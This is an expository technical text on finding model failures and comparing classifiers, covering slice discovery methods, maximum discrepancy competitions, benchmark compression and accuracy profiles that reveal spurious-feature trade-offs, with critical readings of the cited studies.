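Worst-case evaluation cannot find groups defined by unrecorded features, such as the rock beside the bobcats. Slice discovery tries to find such groups from the images themselves. It looks for sets of examples that share a recognisable feature and on which the model often fails.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early method with three steps. First, a network such as CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar lists. CLIP converts text in the same way, so a picture can be compared with a phrase.

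Next, Domino divides the images into slices using a mixture model, a statistical model in which each example belongs to one of several hidden groups. Write z_i for the embedding of image i, y_i for its true label, ŷ_i for the classifier's answer and S for the hidden group. Domino chooses the groups that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S = j) · P(z_i | S = j) · P(y_i | S = j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S = j)^γ.

The term for z_i favours groups of images that look alike. The terms for y_i and ŷ_i favour groups with the same kind of error, such as empty skies that the classifier labels as birds. The number γ sets the balance between the two. At γ = 0, the method groups images by appearance alone. At very high values, it groups them almost entirely by type of error.

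Finally, Domino describes each slice by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the most common class in the slice, and picking the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. The subtraction keeps Domino from describing a slice of bird pictures as "bird".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested slice discovery methods on real data in which they had planted slices, so they knew the right answers. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases the slice was a rare subclass, in others it broke a correlation that held in most of the training data, and in the rest they had given it unusually many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in about 35% to 41% of cases, depending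 on the type of slice.

Domino thus missed most of the slices, even though each test case was built to contain one. On the slices that broke a correlation, which matter most for detecting spurious features, its mixture model did worse than a baseline that sorted examples by true label and predicted label. The test also counted finding mislabeled examples as a success, so a slice that Domino finds could reflect labeling errors rather than a weakness of the model.

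### Do slices lead people to the right conclusion?

A slice is a set of images, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO's everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they produced four slices with Domino, four with a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four by randomly sampling images in which the network missed the object.

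Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of 20 pictures and, for each slice, wrote down where they thought the model did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for other pictures that fitted each description, and found at least 15 for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

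| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino may have had a small advantage because it uses CLIP to form its slices, and Johnson and colleagues also used CLIP to retrieve the pictures for checking. Even so, more than a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were wrong.

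Earlier researchers often judged a slice by its coherence, meaning how many of its pictures fit one description. In this study, coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct (rank correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of a slice's 20 pictures fit the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% across all Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

The likely reason is that these tools favour errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of giraffes, whether or not they stand behind a fence. Given 200 pictures of giraffes behind fences, it will miss about 60. If a tool shows 20 of those 60, the slice is coherent, and anyone looking at it will conclude that the fence caused the errors. Users can recognise the mistake only when they see the other 140 pictures, in which the model found the giraffe.

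People also disagreed about how to describe the slices. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. The students had no special knowledge of the subject matter, and several wanted to see more than 20 pictures, so experts with better tools might do better. But one person's description of a slice is a guess that needs testing on new pictures.

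### CB-SLICE: explanations from inside the model

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP and a list of phrases, so they can be wrong about why the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "black bill" or "medium size", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A user can overwrite a concept and see how the predicted class changes.

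CB-SLICE looks only at examples that the network gets wrong. It first selects the concepts with the most influence on the answers. If c_i is the predicted probability of concept i and ŷ the predicted class probabilities, the influence of the concept on one example is

T_i = (1 − c_i) · D(ŷ with concept i set to 0 ‖ ŷ) + c_i · D(ŷ with concept i set to 1 ‖ ŷ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Next, a mixture model groups the errors by their scores on the selected concepts, with extra terms that favour groups sharing the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. To explain a slice, the method overwrites each concept again and finds those that do most to move examples out of the slice.

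Konforti and colleagues tested this on four datasets with known weak groups. In Waterbirds, for example, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so the weak groups are land birds against water and water birds against land. For each weak group, Precision@10 is the fraction of the ten most typical examples in the best-matching discovered slice that belong to the group. Each table cell gives two results, one for a network trained on the concepts first and then the classes, and one for a network trained on both together.

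| Dataset | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.70 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.95 / 1.00 |

Part of this lead comes from the setup. CB-SLICE discards correct answers first, so weak groups make up a much larger share of the examples it searches. On Waterbirds, the two weak groups make up 5% of the validation images but, going by the reported accuracies, about 44% of the first network's errors. CB-SLICE also produced more slices than Domino on every bottleneck network, 7 to 16 compared with 2 to 7, which gives it more chances of a good match.

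The concept lists also included the causes that CB-SLICE was meant to find. Konforti and colleagues added the backgrounds to the list for Waterbirds and the colour red to the list for MNIST-Sum, where red digits were the planted shortcut. The test therefore shows that CB-SLICE can pick the right cause from a list that contains it. If the list lacked the cause, CB-SLICE could only return the nearest substitute.

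The explanations can still be more informative than the name of a known group. In one slice, the network misclassified land birds as water birds. The background alone could not explain these errors, since the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. CB-SLICE traced the errors to birds that the network had wrongly predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, so an error in size easily led to an error in class.

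This kind of explanation applies only to the bottleneck network. On water birds over land, an ordinary network was right 75% of the time, while the two bottleneck networks were right 48% and 64% of the time. Anyone who trains a bottleneck network to investigate an ordinary one may therefore explain errors that the ordinary one does not make.

### GH-ESD: testing a description on every matching object

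*GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, searches for failures among individual objects rather than whole images, both in object detection and in segmentation, where a model has to trace an object's outline. A detector can find one bicycle in an image and miss another, and methods that mark the whole image as right or wrong don't separate the two. *GH-ESD* also reverses the order of Domino's steps by writing the descriptions first and then looking for objects that fit them.

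A language model lists conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second set of descriptions comes from captions of objects in the dataset. A vision-language model then looks at each object or error region and answers yes or no to whether it fits a description. From the model's raw scores for the two words, GH-ESD computes a degree of fit between 0 and 1:

c = exp(score for "yes") / [exp(score for "yes") + exp(score for "no")].

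If a description captures a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as regions fit it better. GH-ESD takes the regions with a fit above 0.5, sorts them, and measures the slope of error against fit within a sliding window. It keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend.

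This partly solves the giraffe problem, because the test includes objects that fit the description and that the detector handled correctly. The rule is fairly loose, since the steepest window may hold as few as five regions and its slope could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test based on rank correlation and statistical significance. It did about equally well, with a combined score for precision and recall of 0.78 compared with 0.77, and the result remained stable after they corrected for testing many descriptions.

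For the evaluation, three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several detectors and one segmentation model on about 12,000 images and defined 42 slices, 21 for each task. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64). On the segmentation slices it averaged 0.805, but it scored zero on surfboards lying on land.

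These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the 42 slices with the correct answer. A real model also makes many errors that fit no pattern, and a search method has to separate those from the systematic ones. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues list Domino at 1.00 on Waterbirds, a figure they took from earlier work, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of validation data, since Konforti and colleagues resampled theirs to keep the weak groups rare.

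GH-ESD also produced far fewer descriptions than HiBug2 (102 compared with 3,666), and a larger share of them matched a slice the experts had defined (74% compared with 36%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had helped write GH-ESD's descriptions, judged the matches. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Konforti and colleagues repeated Johnson and colleagues' test of whether people draw correct conclusions from the output.

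Zhang and colleagues tested whether a discovered slice helps to repair a model. They took the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person", found matching pictures in COCO's training data, and trained a detector further with extra weight on the groups where its loss was high. Its score for bicycles, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary further training on all the bicycle pictures raised it only to 28.6. However, the run that used the slice also had a five times higher learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. Some of the improvement may have come from this faster training rather than from knowing where the detector failed.

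## Choosing examples on which models disagree: the maximum discrepancy competition

A tester can search for disagreements between models without any labels, then label only the few examples the search returns. Searching for one model's errors instead requires the correct label for every example searched.

### Why disagreement separates models

An example that every model gets right adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot help to rank the models. The same is true of an example that every model gets wrong. In general, if a share p of the models is right on an example, its column in the correctness matrix has the variance

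p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 when half the models are right, 0.0475 when 95% are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. An example separates a pair of models when one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and an example that ten models get right separates 10 × 10 = 100 of them, while one that 19 get right separates only 19.

Calculating this variance requires labels, because it depends on which answers are right. A search without labels has to rely on differences between the answers, and two different answers can both be wrong.

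### How the competition picks its photographs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, introduced the maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition to compare image classifiers on images where they disagree. They downloaded 168,000 Flickr photographs for the 200 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-A also covers, taking only those uploaded after 2013 to avoid overlap with ImageNet. They then ran eleven ImageNet classifiers, which form 55 pairs, on the whole pool.

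For each pair of models, Wang and colleagues looked for the photographs on which the two answers were furthest apart. They measured distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, so that a confusion between two breeds of dog would count as smaller than one between a dog and a watermelon. Each link joins a general term to a more specific one and has a weight proportional to 2^(−l), where l is the depth of the general term. The distance between two answers is the sum of the weights along the shortest path between them.

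The weight halves with each level, so a path through very general terms is much longer than one that stays among specific terms. The distance between "drake" and "American coot", both water birds, is 0.0037. The distance between "fountain" and "church" is 0.0859, about 23 times as large.

A photograph qualified only if both classifiers were at least 80% confident in their answers. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a classifier's low-confidence mistakes reveal little about how to improve it. Some photographs also showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so any answer would be wrong, and they wanted to count such errors only when the classifier was confident. Because of the threshold, the competition cannot find low-confidence errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this use of confidence lacks a firm theoretical basis.

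To keep the selection varied, they allowed at most three photographs with the same predicted label. They then took the k = 30 photographs with the largest distances for each pair.

### Why a larger pool needs no more labels

Thirty photographs for each of 55 pairs makes 1,650. For m classifiers, the number to label is at most

k · m(m − 1) / 2,

which does not depend on the size of the pool. With 16.8 million photographs, the computers would have a hundred times as much work, but people would still label 1,650. Adding a twelfth classifier would require 11 × 30 = 330 more. The cost does grow quickly with the number of classifiers, because 100 of them form 4,950 pairs and would need up to 148,500 labels.

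A larger pool also changes what the competition measures, because the ranking then depends on rarer and more extreme photographs. Thirty photographs are one in 5,600 of a pool of 168,000, but one in 560,000 of a pool of 16.8 million.

### Three possible outcomes

Five graduate students in computer vision judged whether each photograph contained the object the first classifier had named, and whether it contained the object the second had named. This is much easier than choosing the right label from 1,000 classes. The majority decided each answer. If more than three students found a photograph hard to label, the next one on the list replaced it.

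In 53.5% of the photographs, exactly one classifier was right, and these give the clearest evidence about which of the two is better. In 32.9%, both were right, which can happen when a picture shows two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. In 13.6%, both were wrong. The students did not supply the correct label for these, so it is unknown which classifier came closer.

The competition leaves out errors that two classifiers share. VGG16BN and ResNet34, two of the eleven classifiers, gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, so a search for disagreement between them would skip all 3,149.

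### From pairs to a ranking

Write a_ij for the accuracy of classifier i on the photographs chosen for its contest with classifier j. The ratio b_ij = a_ij / a_ji then measures how far i beats j. Wang and colleagues put these ratios in a table B and computed its principal eigenvector, the list of positive scores r that satisfies

λ r_i = Σ_j b_ij r_j

for the largest possible λ. A classifier gets a high score by beating others clearly, and wins over high-scoring opponents count for more.

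At the average rates, a pair's 30 photographs would include about ten that both classifiers get right, sixteen that only one gets right and four that neither does. Suppose the first classifier is right on twelve of the sixteen. It is then right on 22 photographs in total and the second on 14, so the ratio is 22/14, or about 1.57. With only these two classifiers, the scores would be 0.61 and 0.39. The ratio is much closer to 1 than the three-to-one ratio on the sixteen photographs, because the ten that both get right count for both classifiers.

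The table gives the results, which date from 2020 and cover classifiers that newer ones have long since overtaken.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet rank | MAD rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101 | 85.44% | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.48% | 2 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74% | 3 | 7 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.51% | 4 | 4 |
| SENet154 | 81.30% | 5 | 3 |
| WRN101-2 | 78.85% | 6 | 6 |
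| SE-ResNet-101 | 78.40% | 7 | 5 |
| ResNeXt101 | 78.19% | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37% | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16BN | 73.36% | 10 | 9 |
| ResNet34 | 73.31% | 11 | 11 |

The two rankings are similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 when calculated from these ranks (the paper gives 0.89). PNASNet-5-Large moved most, falling from third place to seventh. VGG16BN finished ahead of ResNet101 despite being four points less accurate on ImageNet, and the two classifiers with "SE" in their names each rose two places. Wang and colleagues suggest that these shifts reflect the strengths of particular designs. That is possible, but each design is represented by only one or two classifiers, and the ranking has no confidence intervals.

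They also recomputed the ranking with fewer photographs per pair. With more than 15, the new ranking's Spearman correlation with the ranking from all 30 was above 0.90. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the smaller sets are contained in the full one. A set of 16 already includes more than half of the 30 photographs, and a set of 29 includes nearly all of them. A better test would repeat the competition on a new pool.

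Some of the chosen photographs suggest that classifiers rely on spurious correlations. Classifiers predicted with high confidence a snorkel in an underwater scene without one, a basketball on an empty court, and a toaster next to toasted bread. Wang and colleagues found these examples by looking through the pictures and do not report how common such errors were.

### Competitions between language models

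Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to eight language models in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. For each pair of models, they chose the instructions that drew the least similar responses. They penalized instructions that resembled those already chosen, because the search might otherwise return many versions of the same failure. People then picked the better response or declared a tie. Disagreement is weaker evidence of error here than in image classification, because two very different responses can both be good.

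A more recent version ranks reward models, which score language models' responses and guide their training. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten of them in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For each of the 45 pairs, they selected the ten cases on which the two reward models disagreed most about which of two responses was better and by how much. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged the 450 cases. In a check on 200 cases, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

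Luo and colleagues tested the ranking's stability more thoroughly. The ranking from five cases per pair of reward models was very close to the one from 100, although the two sets of cases overlapped by just 5%. They also repeated the competition five times with newly sampled prompts and responses, and most reward models kept the same rank or moved by one place. When they selected cases at random, the rankings varied much more. The competition's ranking also differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2, a fixed test for reward models.

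The best reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its cases, and the worst in 24.9%. When two reward models prefer opposite responses, one is right and the other wrong, so their average is 50% however good they both are. The average across all ten was 49.9%. The worst model could therefore still do better than a coin toss in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues also warn that their own competition compares models but does not measure how good any of them is.

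### Using disagreement to predict the full score

Other researchers use small subsets to save computing time, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark without running it on every question. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on this problem, which they call benchmark compression. A method succeeds if its estimate is close to the score or ranking on the full benchmark.

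Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, select questions by disagreement. They first run a population of source models on the full benchmark. Write f_c^m(x) for the probability that model m gives to answer c on question x. One of their two measures of disagreement is

Σ_c max_m f_c^m(x).

To measure disagreement, the paper takes the highest probability that any model gives to each possible answer and adds these up. The sum is 1 if all models give identical probabilities. If all models are certain, it equals the number of different answers they give. The paper also divides the sum by the number of possible answers, which does not affect the ranking of questions with the same number of choices.

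DISCO keeps the 100 questions with the highest values. A new model answers only these questions. A second model, trained on the source models' results, then predicts the new model's full score from those answers. Rubinstein and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They used older language models as sources and about 40 newer ones as targets.

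| Method, with 100 MMLU questions | Mean error in points | Rank correlation with full scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| Random questions, learned prediction | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| Questions with most disagreement, learned prediction | 1.07 | 0.987 |

The learned prediction accounts for most of the reduction in error, and choosing questions by disagreement accounts for most of the improvement in ranking. On ImageNet, DISCO reached an error of 0.63 points and a rank correlation of 0.969 with 100 images. Evaluating a model this way on MMLU takes 99.3% less compute than a full run. But running the source models takes a lot of compute, so unless their results are already available, the method saves compute overall only after 389 evaluations.

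Rubinstein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for selecting by disagreement. Their second measure is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. They prove that this equals the information a model's answer gives about its overall score when no two models have the same score, because knowing the score then identifies the model. The measure is therefore high for any question that helps tell models apart, whether the better or the worse ones get it right.

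### Anchor points

Anchor points serve the same purpose but do not depend on disagreement. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Anchor Points* that a language model's confidence in the correct answer to one question often predicts its confidence in the correct answer to another. They group questions for which this confidence rises and falls together across models, keep one question from each group, and weight it by group size. They avoided selecting the questions that best separate models because doing so tends to drop very easy and very hard questions, leaving an unrepresentative set.

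In their main test, Vivek and colleagues ranked 77 combinations of language model and prompt on six tasks, using between 1 and 30 questions. The average rank correlation was 0.612 for anchor points and 0.528 for random questions. They warn that anchor points do less well relative to random sampling as subsets grow. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 44 text benchmarks. With 2% of the questions, the mean error was 7.68 points for anchor points and 7.37 for random sampling. With half the questions, the errors were 4.72 and 1.05.

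All these predictions rely on new models behaving like the old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested eleven methods on 19 benchmarks and found that most lost their advantage over a random sample when the new models were better than the old ones. DISCO has a similar weakness. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the weaker half of their models to predict the scores of the top 30%, DISCO's rank correlation was 0.892, compared with 0.874 for random questions. They consider such a large performance gap between the two groups of models unrealistic in practice.

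### Would a compressed test reveal a hidden failure?

An accurate estimate of an average hides the same failures as the average itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 camera photographs, a perfect compression method would return 75% for model A and 67% for model B, which would not show that B is better at night.

Inspecting anchor points is a poor way to find rare failures. A small group of examples with an unusual pattern of errors has little effect on how well the anchors represent the whole set, so it may get no anchor. Vivek and colleagues found such a group in a set of film-review sentences, and the anchors represented it badly regardless of which source models or how many anchors they used. They warn that small test sets may exclude minorities in the data, such as languages with few speakers.

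DISCO's subset is more promising, because models disagree on examples where their ranking reverses. The subset would include some of these examples if the disagreement were strong enough. But they would be mixed with ordinary hard questions that the better models get right, and the method does not separate them. The subset would also miss any question on which all the source models confidently give the same wrong answer.

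### Disagreement does not show which models are wrong

Selecting every example that exactly one of two models gets right cannot change which one leads. A got 750 of the 1,000 photographs right and B got 670. Removing the photographs that both got right lowers both totals by the same number, and removing those that both got wrong lowers neither, so A still leads by 80 photographs.

If the two models' errors are independent within the daylight photographs and within the night ones, 394 photographs remain:

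| | 238 daylight photographs | 156 night photographs | All 394 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 189 | 48 | 237 |
| Only B right | 49 | 108 | 157 |

A's lead has grown from 8 percentage points to 20, and the reversal at night is as well hidden as before. The MAD competition keeps only the most extreme disagreements, so its ranking can differ from the ranking on the full pool, but its selection rule does not favour photographs that the weaker classifier gets right.

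The same problem arises with many models. Suppose ten of twenty models have high ID accuracy and ten have low. Only the ten stronger models classify one photograph correctly, and only the ten weaker ones classify another correctly. Both photographs have p = 0.5 and the maximum variance of 0.25, but the first supports the usual ranking and the second reverses it. A search must also use each model's ID accuracy to tell them apart.

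## Examples that better models get wrong more often: CIFAR-10-NEG and Camelyon17

If we sort the rows of a correctness matrix by ID accuracy, each column shows whether better models get that example right more often or less often. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) turned each column into a curve and used these curves to build a test set on which better models do worse.

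### Accuracy profiles

The accuracy profile of an image is the chance that a model classifies it correctly, as a function of the model's overall accuracy. Take a training procedure T that gets better with more resources n, such as more training time. Let n(p) be the amount at which its models reach an overall accuracy of p on ID data. The profile of image z is then

A_z(p) = probability that a model from T(n(p)) classifies z correctly.

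The probability is taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. If eight of ten networks with 60% overall accuracy classify a certain ship correctly, but only five of ten with 80% accuracy do, the ship's profile falls from about 0.8 to about 0.5.

To estimate profiles for CIFAR-10, Kaplun and colleagues trained a network 50 times from random starting weights, each time on a random 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. They tested it on all 10,000 test images twice per epoch (one pass through the training data), for 30 epochs. Each run gave them weak networks from early in training and strong ones from later. They then smoothed the results and read off each image's curve at 50 evenly spaced levels of overall accuracy.

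The accuracy of these models on any set of images is the average of the images' profiles. On the ID test set, this average must equal p, because p is the accuracy on that set. Some profiles can therefore fall only if others rise faster than p. If accuracy fell by 20 points on 30% of the images while overall accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the other 70% would have to rise by about 37 points on average, but a plot of average accuracy would show only the 20-point gain.

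### How common each shape is

Kaplun and colleagues measured how much a profile falls with a non-monotonicity score, which adds up all its downward movements and ignores the upward ones:

score(z) = ∫₀¹ max(0, −dA_z/dp) dp.

A profile that rises from 0.2 to 0.8, drops to 0.5 and climbs to 0.9 has a score of 0.3. An image counts as non-monotone if its score is above 0.1. Each remaining image is classed as easy, hard or compatible, depending on which of three templates its profile is closest to. Easy images have profiles that stay near 1, hard images have profiles that stay near 0, and compatible images have profiles that follow the overall accuracy, A_z(p) = p.

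The table gives the percentage of each type that Kaplun and colleagues found. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for the other sets.

| Test set | Compatible (rising) | Easy (flat, high) | Hard (flat, low) | Non-monotone (falling somewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.6 | 18.6 | 9.1 | 30.6 |
| ImageNet | 47.6 | 8.6 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| ImageNet-v2 (newly collected imitation) | 39.4 | 5.3 | 30.4 | 24.9 |
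| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 18.7 | 2.1 | 54.1 | 25.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 9.4 | under 1 | 74.5 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 0 | 0 | 85.3 | 14.7 |

Most ImageNet-A images have flat, low profiles, as expected for images chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong. To find a reversal, we have to search for images with falling profiles instead.

The last column overstates how many images reverse the ranking. An image whose profile climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 with one dip of 0.15 counts as non-monotone, although the best models do far better on it than the worst. Chance also raises the score, because random dips add to it and random rises don't cancel them. This matters most for the ImageNet figures, which use ten training runs per architecture, so a single network that switches from right to wrong lowers an unsmoothed profile by 0.1.

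Some profiles fall for reasons other than spurious features. In one ImageNet photograph labeled "Dalmatian", only the more accurate networks also detect a soccer ball, which makes them less likely to predict the label. In another, weak networks confidently mistake corn cobs for a honeycomb, while somewhat better ones rule out honeycomb without yet confidently predicting corn. Wrong labels also produce falling profiles, since a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong.

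Falling profiles rule out one simple explanation of accuracy on the line. That explanation is a toy model, proposed earlier by other researchers, in which every classifier has a skill s, every image has a difficulty d, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More skill raises that chance on every image, so no choice of images could reverse the classifiers' ranking. Kaplun and colleagues similarly prove that more data never lowers an ideal Bayesian learner's expected accuracy on any input if its prior assumptions are correct. A reversal therefore requires models that differ in more than skill, for instance in which features they use.

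### Building CIFAR-10-NEG

To build CIFAR-10-NEG, Kaplun and colleagues collected falling profiles into a test set. They started from the test images of CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a CLIP model further on CIFAR-10 and discarded every image whose label it did not predict. This was meant to remove wrong and ambiguous labels.
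2. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights and computed the non-monotonicity score of each remaining image.
3. They kept the 100 images with the highest scores in each class, 1,000 in all.

As ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-NEG fell by about 20 points. This was expected because the images were selected for this behaviour in ResNet-18. DenseNet-121 showed the same decline, which is better evidence because that model was not used to select the images.

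DenseNet-121 still behaves much like ResNet-18. Kaplun and colleagues compared the class probabilities that two kinds of network gave to the same images at equal overall accuracy, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 were only 0.09 apart when both started from random weights. The decline on DenseNet-121 therefore shows that the result extends beyond one architecture, but not that very different models would also decline.

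The label check is a heuristic, as Kaplun and colleagues acknowledge. It removes images on which CLIP and the label disagree, so a mislabelled image stays in the set if CLIP makes the same mistake. It also removes correctly labelled images that CLIP misclassifies. CIFAR-10-NEG therefore contains only images that at least one strong pretrained model can classify.

### Pretraining reverses the trend

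The decline disappeared when Kaplun and colleagues used pretrained networks. They trained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then on CIFAR-10. As these networks improved on CIFAR-10, they also improved on CIFAR-10-NEG, as did CLIP.

CLIP's result is partly due to how the images in CIFAR-10-NEG were selected. The dataset keeps only images that the fully trained CLIP model classifies correctly, so that model scores 100% and its accuracy could hardly have fallen towards the end of training. The two other networks were not used to filter the images, so their results are better evidence. However, CINIC-10 includes many shrunken ImageNet pictures, so these networks may have been pretrained on some of the test images.

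The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set shows a similar effect without this selection. Pretraining reduced the share of non-monotone images for ResNet-18 from 30.6% to 5.5% and raised the share of compatible images from 41.6% to 87.2%. Pretraining also affected class probabilities much more than architecture did. ResNet-18 was 0.42 away from its own pretrained version, more than four times its distance from an unpretrained DenseNet-121.

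Whether an image has a falling profile thus depends on both the image and how the models were trained. The same 1,000 images with the same labels produce an inverse line for one population of models and a rising line for another.

### Retraining the last layer on Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues found an inverse trend without selecting any examples. They trained many versions of one network, rather than different architectures, to detect tumours in the Camelyon17 tissue images.

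They began with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the makers of WILDS had trained from different random seeds. In each network, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. They did this from ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models. The 100 models from each network shared the same features but combined them differently.

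Ordinary training tends to settle on similar combinations, so they also trained groups of 24 last layers to rely on different features. The gradient ∇g_i(h) shows which changes to the features h would most affect the answer of last layer g_i. Two layers that rely on the same features have gradients pointing the same way, and the dot product of those gradients is large. Teney and colleagues added these dot products to the usual training loss:

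total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h),

where h holds the features of training image x. Minimising this pushes the 24 layers apart. They set λ = 10 and repeated the procedure for all 1,000 combinations, which gave 24,000 further models.

In separate plots for each original network, OOD accuracy fell as the models' ID accuracy rose. For the ordinary models, this was mainly because training for more epochs raised ID accuracy slightly but lowered OOD accuracy. Their ID accuracy varied so little that the decline was visible in some plots only after zooming in. The models with varied features covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, which made the decline obvious. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and declined.

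### How pooling the models hides the decline

Teney and colleagues then kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The decline disappeared, and the models formed a nearly vertical line, with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one network goes from 97.0% ID and 80% OOD accuracy after one epoch to 97.4% and 76% after ten. Another goes from 97.0% and 70% to 97.4% and 66%. Both lose four points of OOD accuracy as they gain ID accuracy. If we keep only the ten-epoch versions, two dots remain at 97.4% ID accuracy, one ten points above the other, and neither decline is visible.

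Researchers commonly keep only the version of each model with the best ID accuracy. This also prevents them from observing a trade-off, because it discards the versions that might have done better on shifted data. Teney and colleagues also argue that testing many architectures does not guarantee variety, because different architectures can learn similar shortcuts. The small distance between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 in Kaplun and colleagues' comparison supports this argument.

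The Camelyon17 result warrants caution. Teney and colleagues judged the trends from plots and did not report correlations. The clearest declines depend on models that few people would train, with settings chosen to produce a wide range of ID accuracies. The experiment also varied only the last layer, so whole networks trained to use different features might behave differently. Specialised methods that add knowledge about the task have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in this experiment, so the decline does not set a limit on what is possible.

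### One robust and one spurious feature

Teney and colleagues explain the trade-off with a linear regression model that predicts a number from robust and spurious features. They prove that adding a spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature's reliability changes enough between the ID and OOD data.

A case with one feature of each kind can be worked out by hand. Let the robust feature be r, with

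y = r + e,

where e is random noise with variance 1. The spurious feature is

s = y + u,

where the noise u has variance 1 on ID data and 9 on OOD data. The feature s is thus a fairly good copy of the answer at home and a poor one elsewhere. A model that puts weight w on s predicts (1 − w)r + ws. Its error is (1 − w)e − wu, so its mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w² · Var(u).

| Weight on the spurious feature | ID error | OOD error |
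|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Training on ID data leads to w = 0.5, which minimises the ID error. As w increases from 0 to 0.1, the ID and OOD errors both fall, because even a poor copy of the answer contains some information. Beyond 0.1, the ID error keeps falling while the OOD error rises. Some of the Camelyon17 plots have a peak with this shape.

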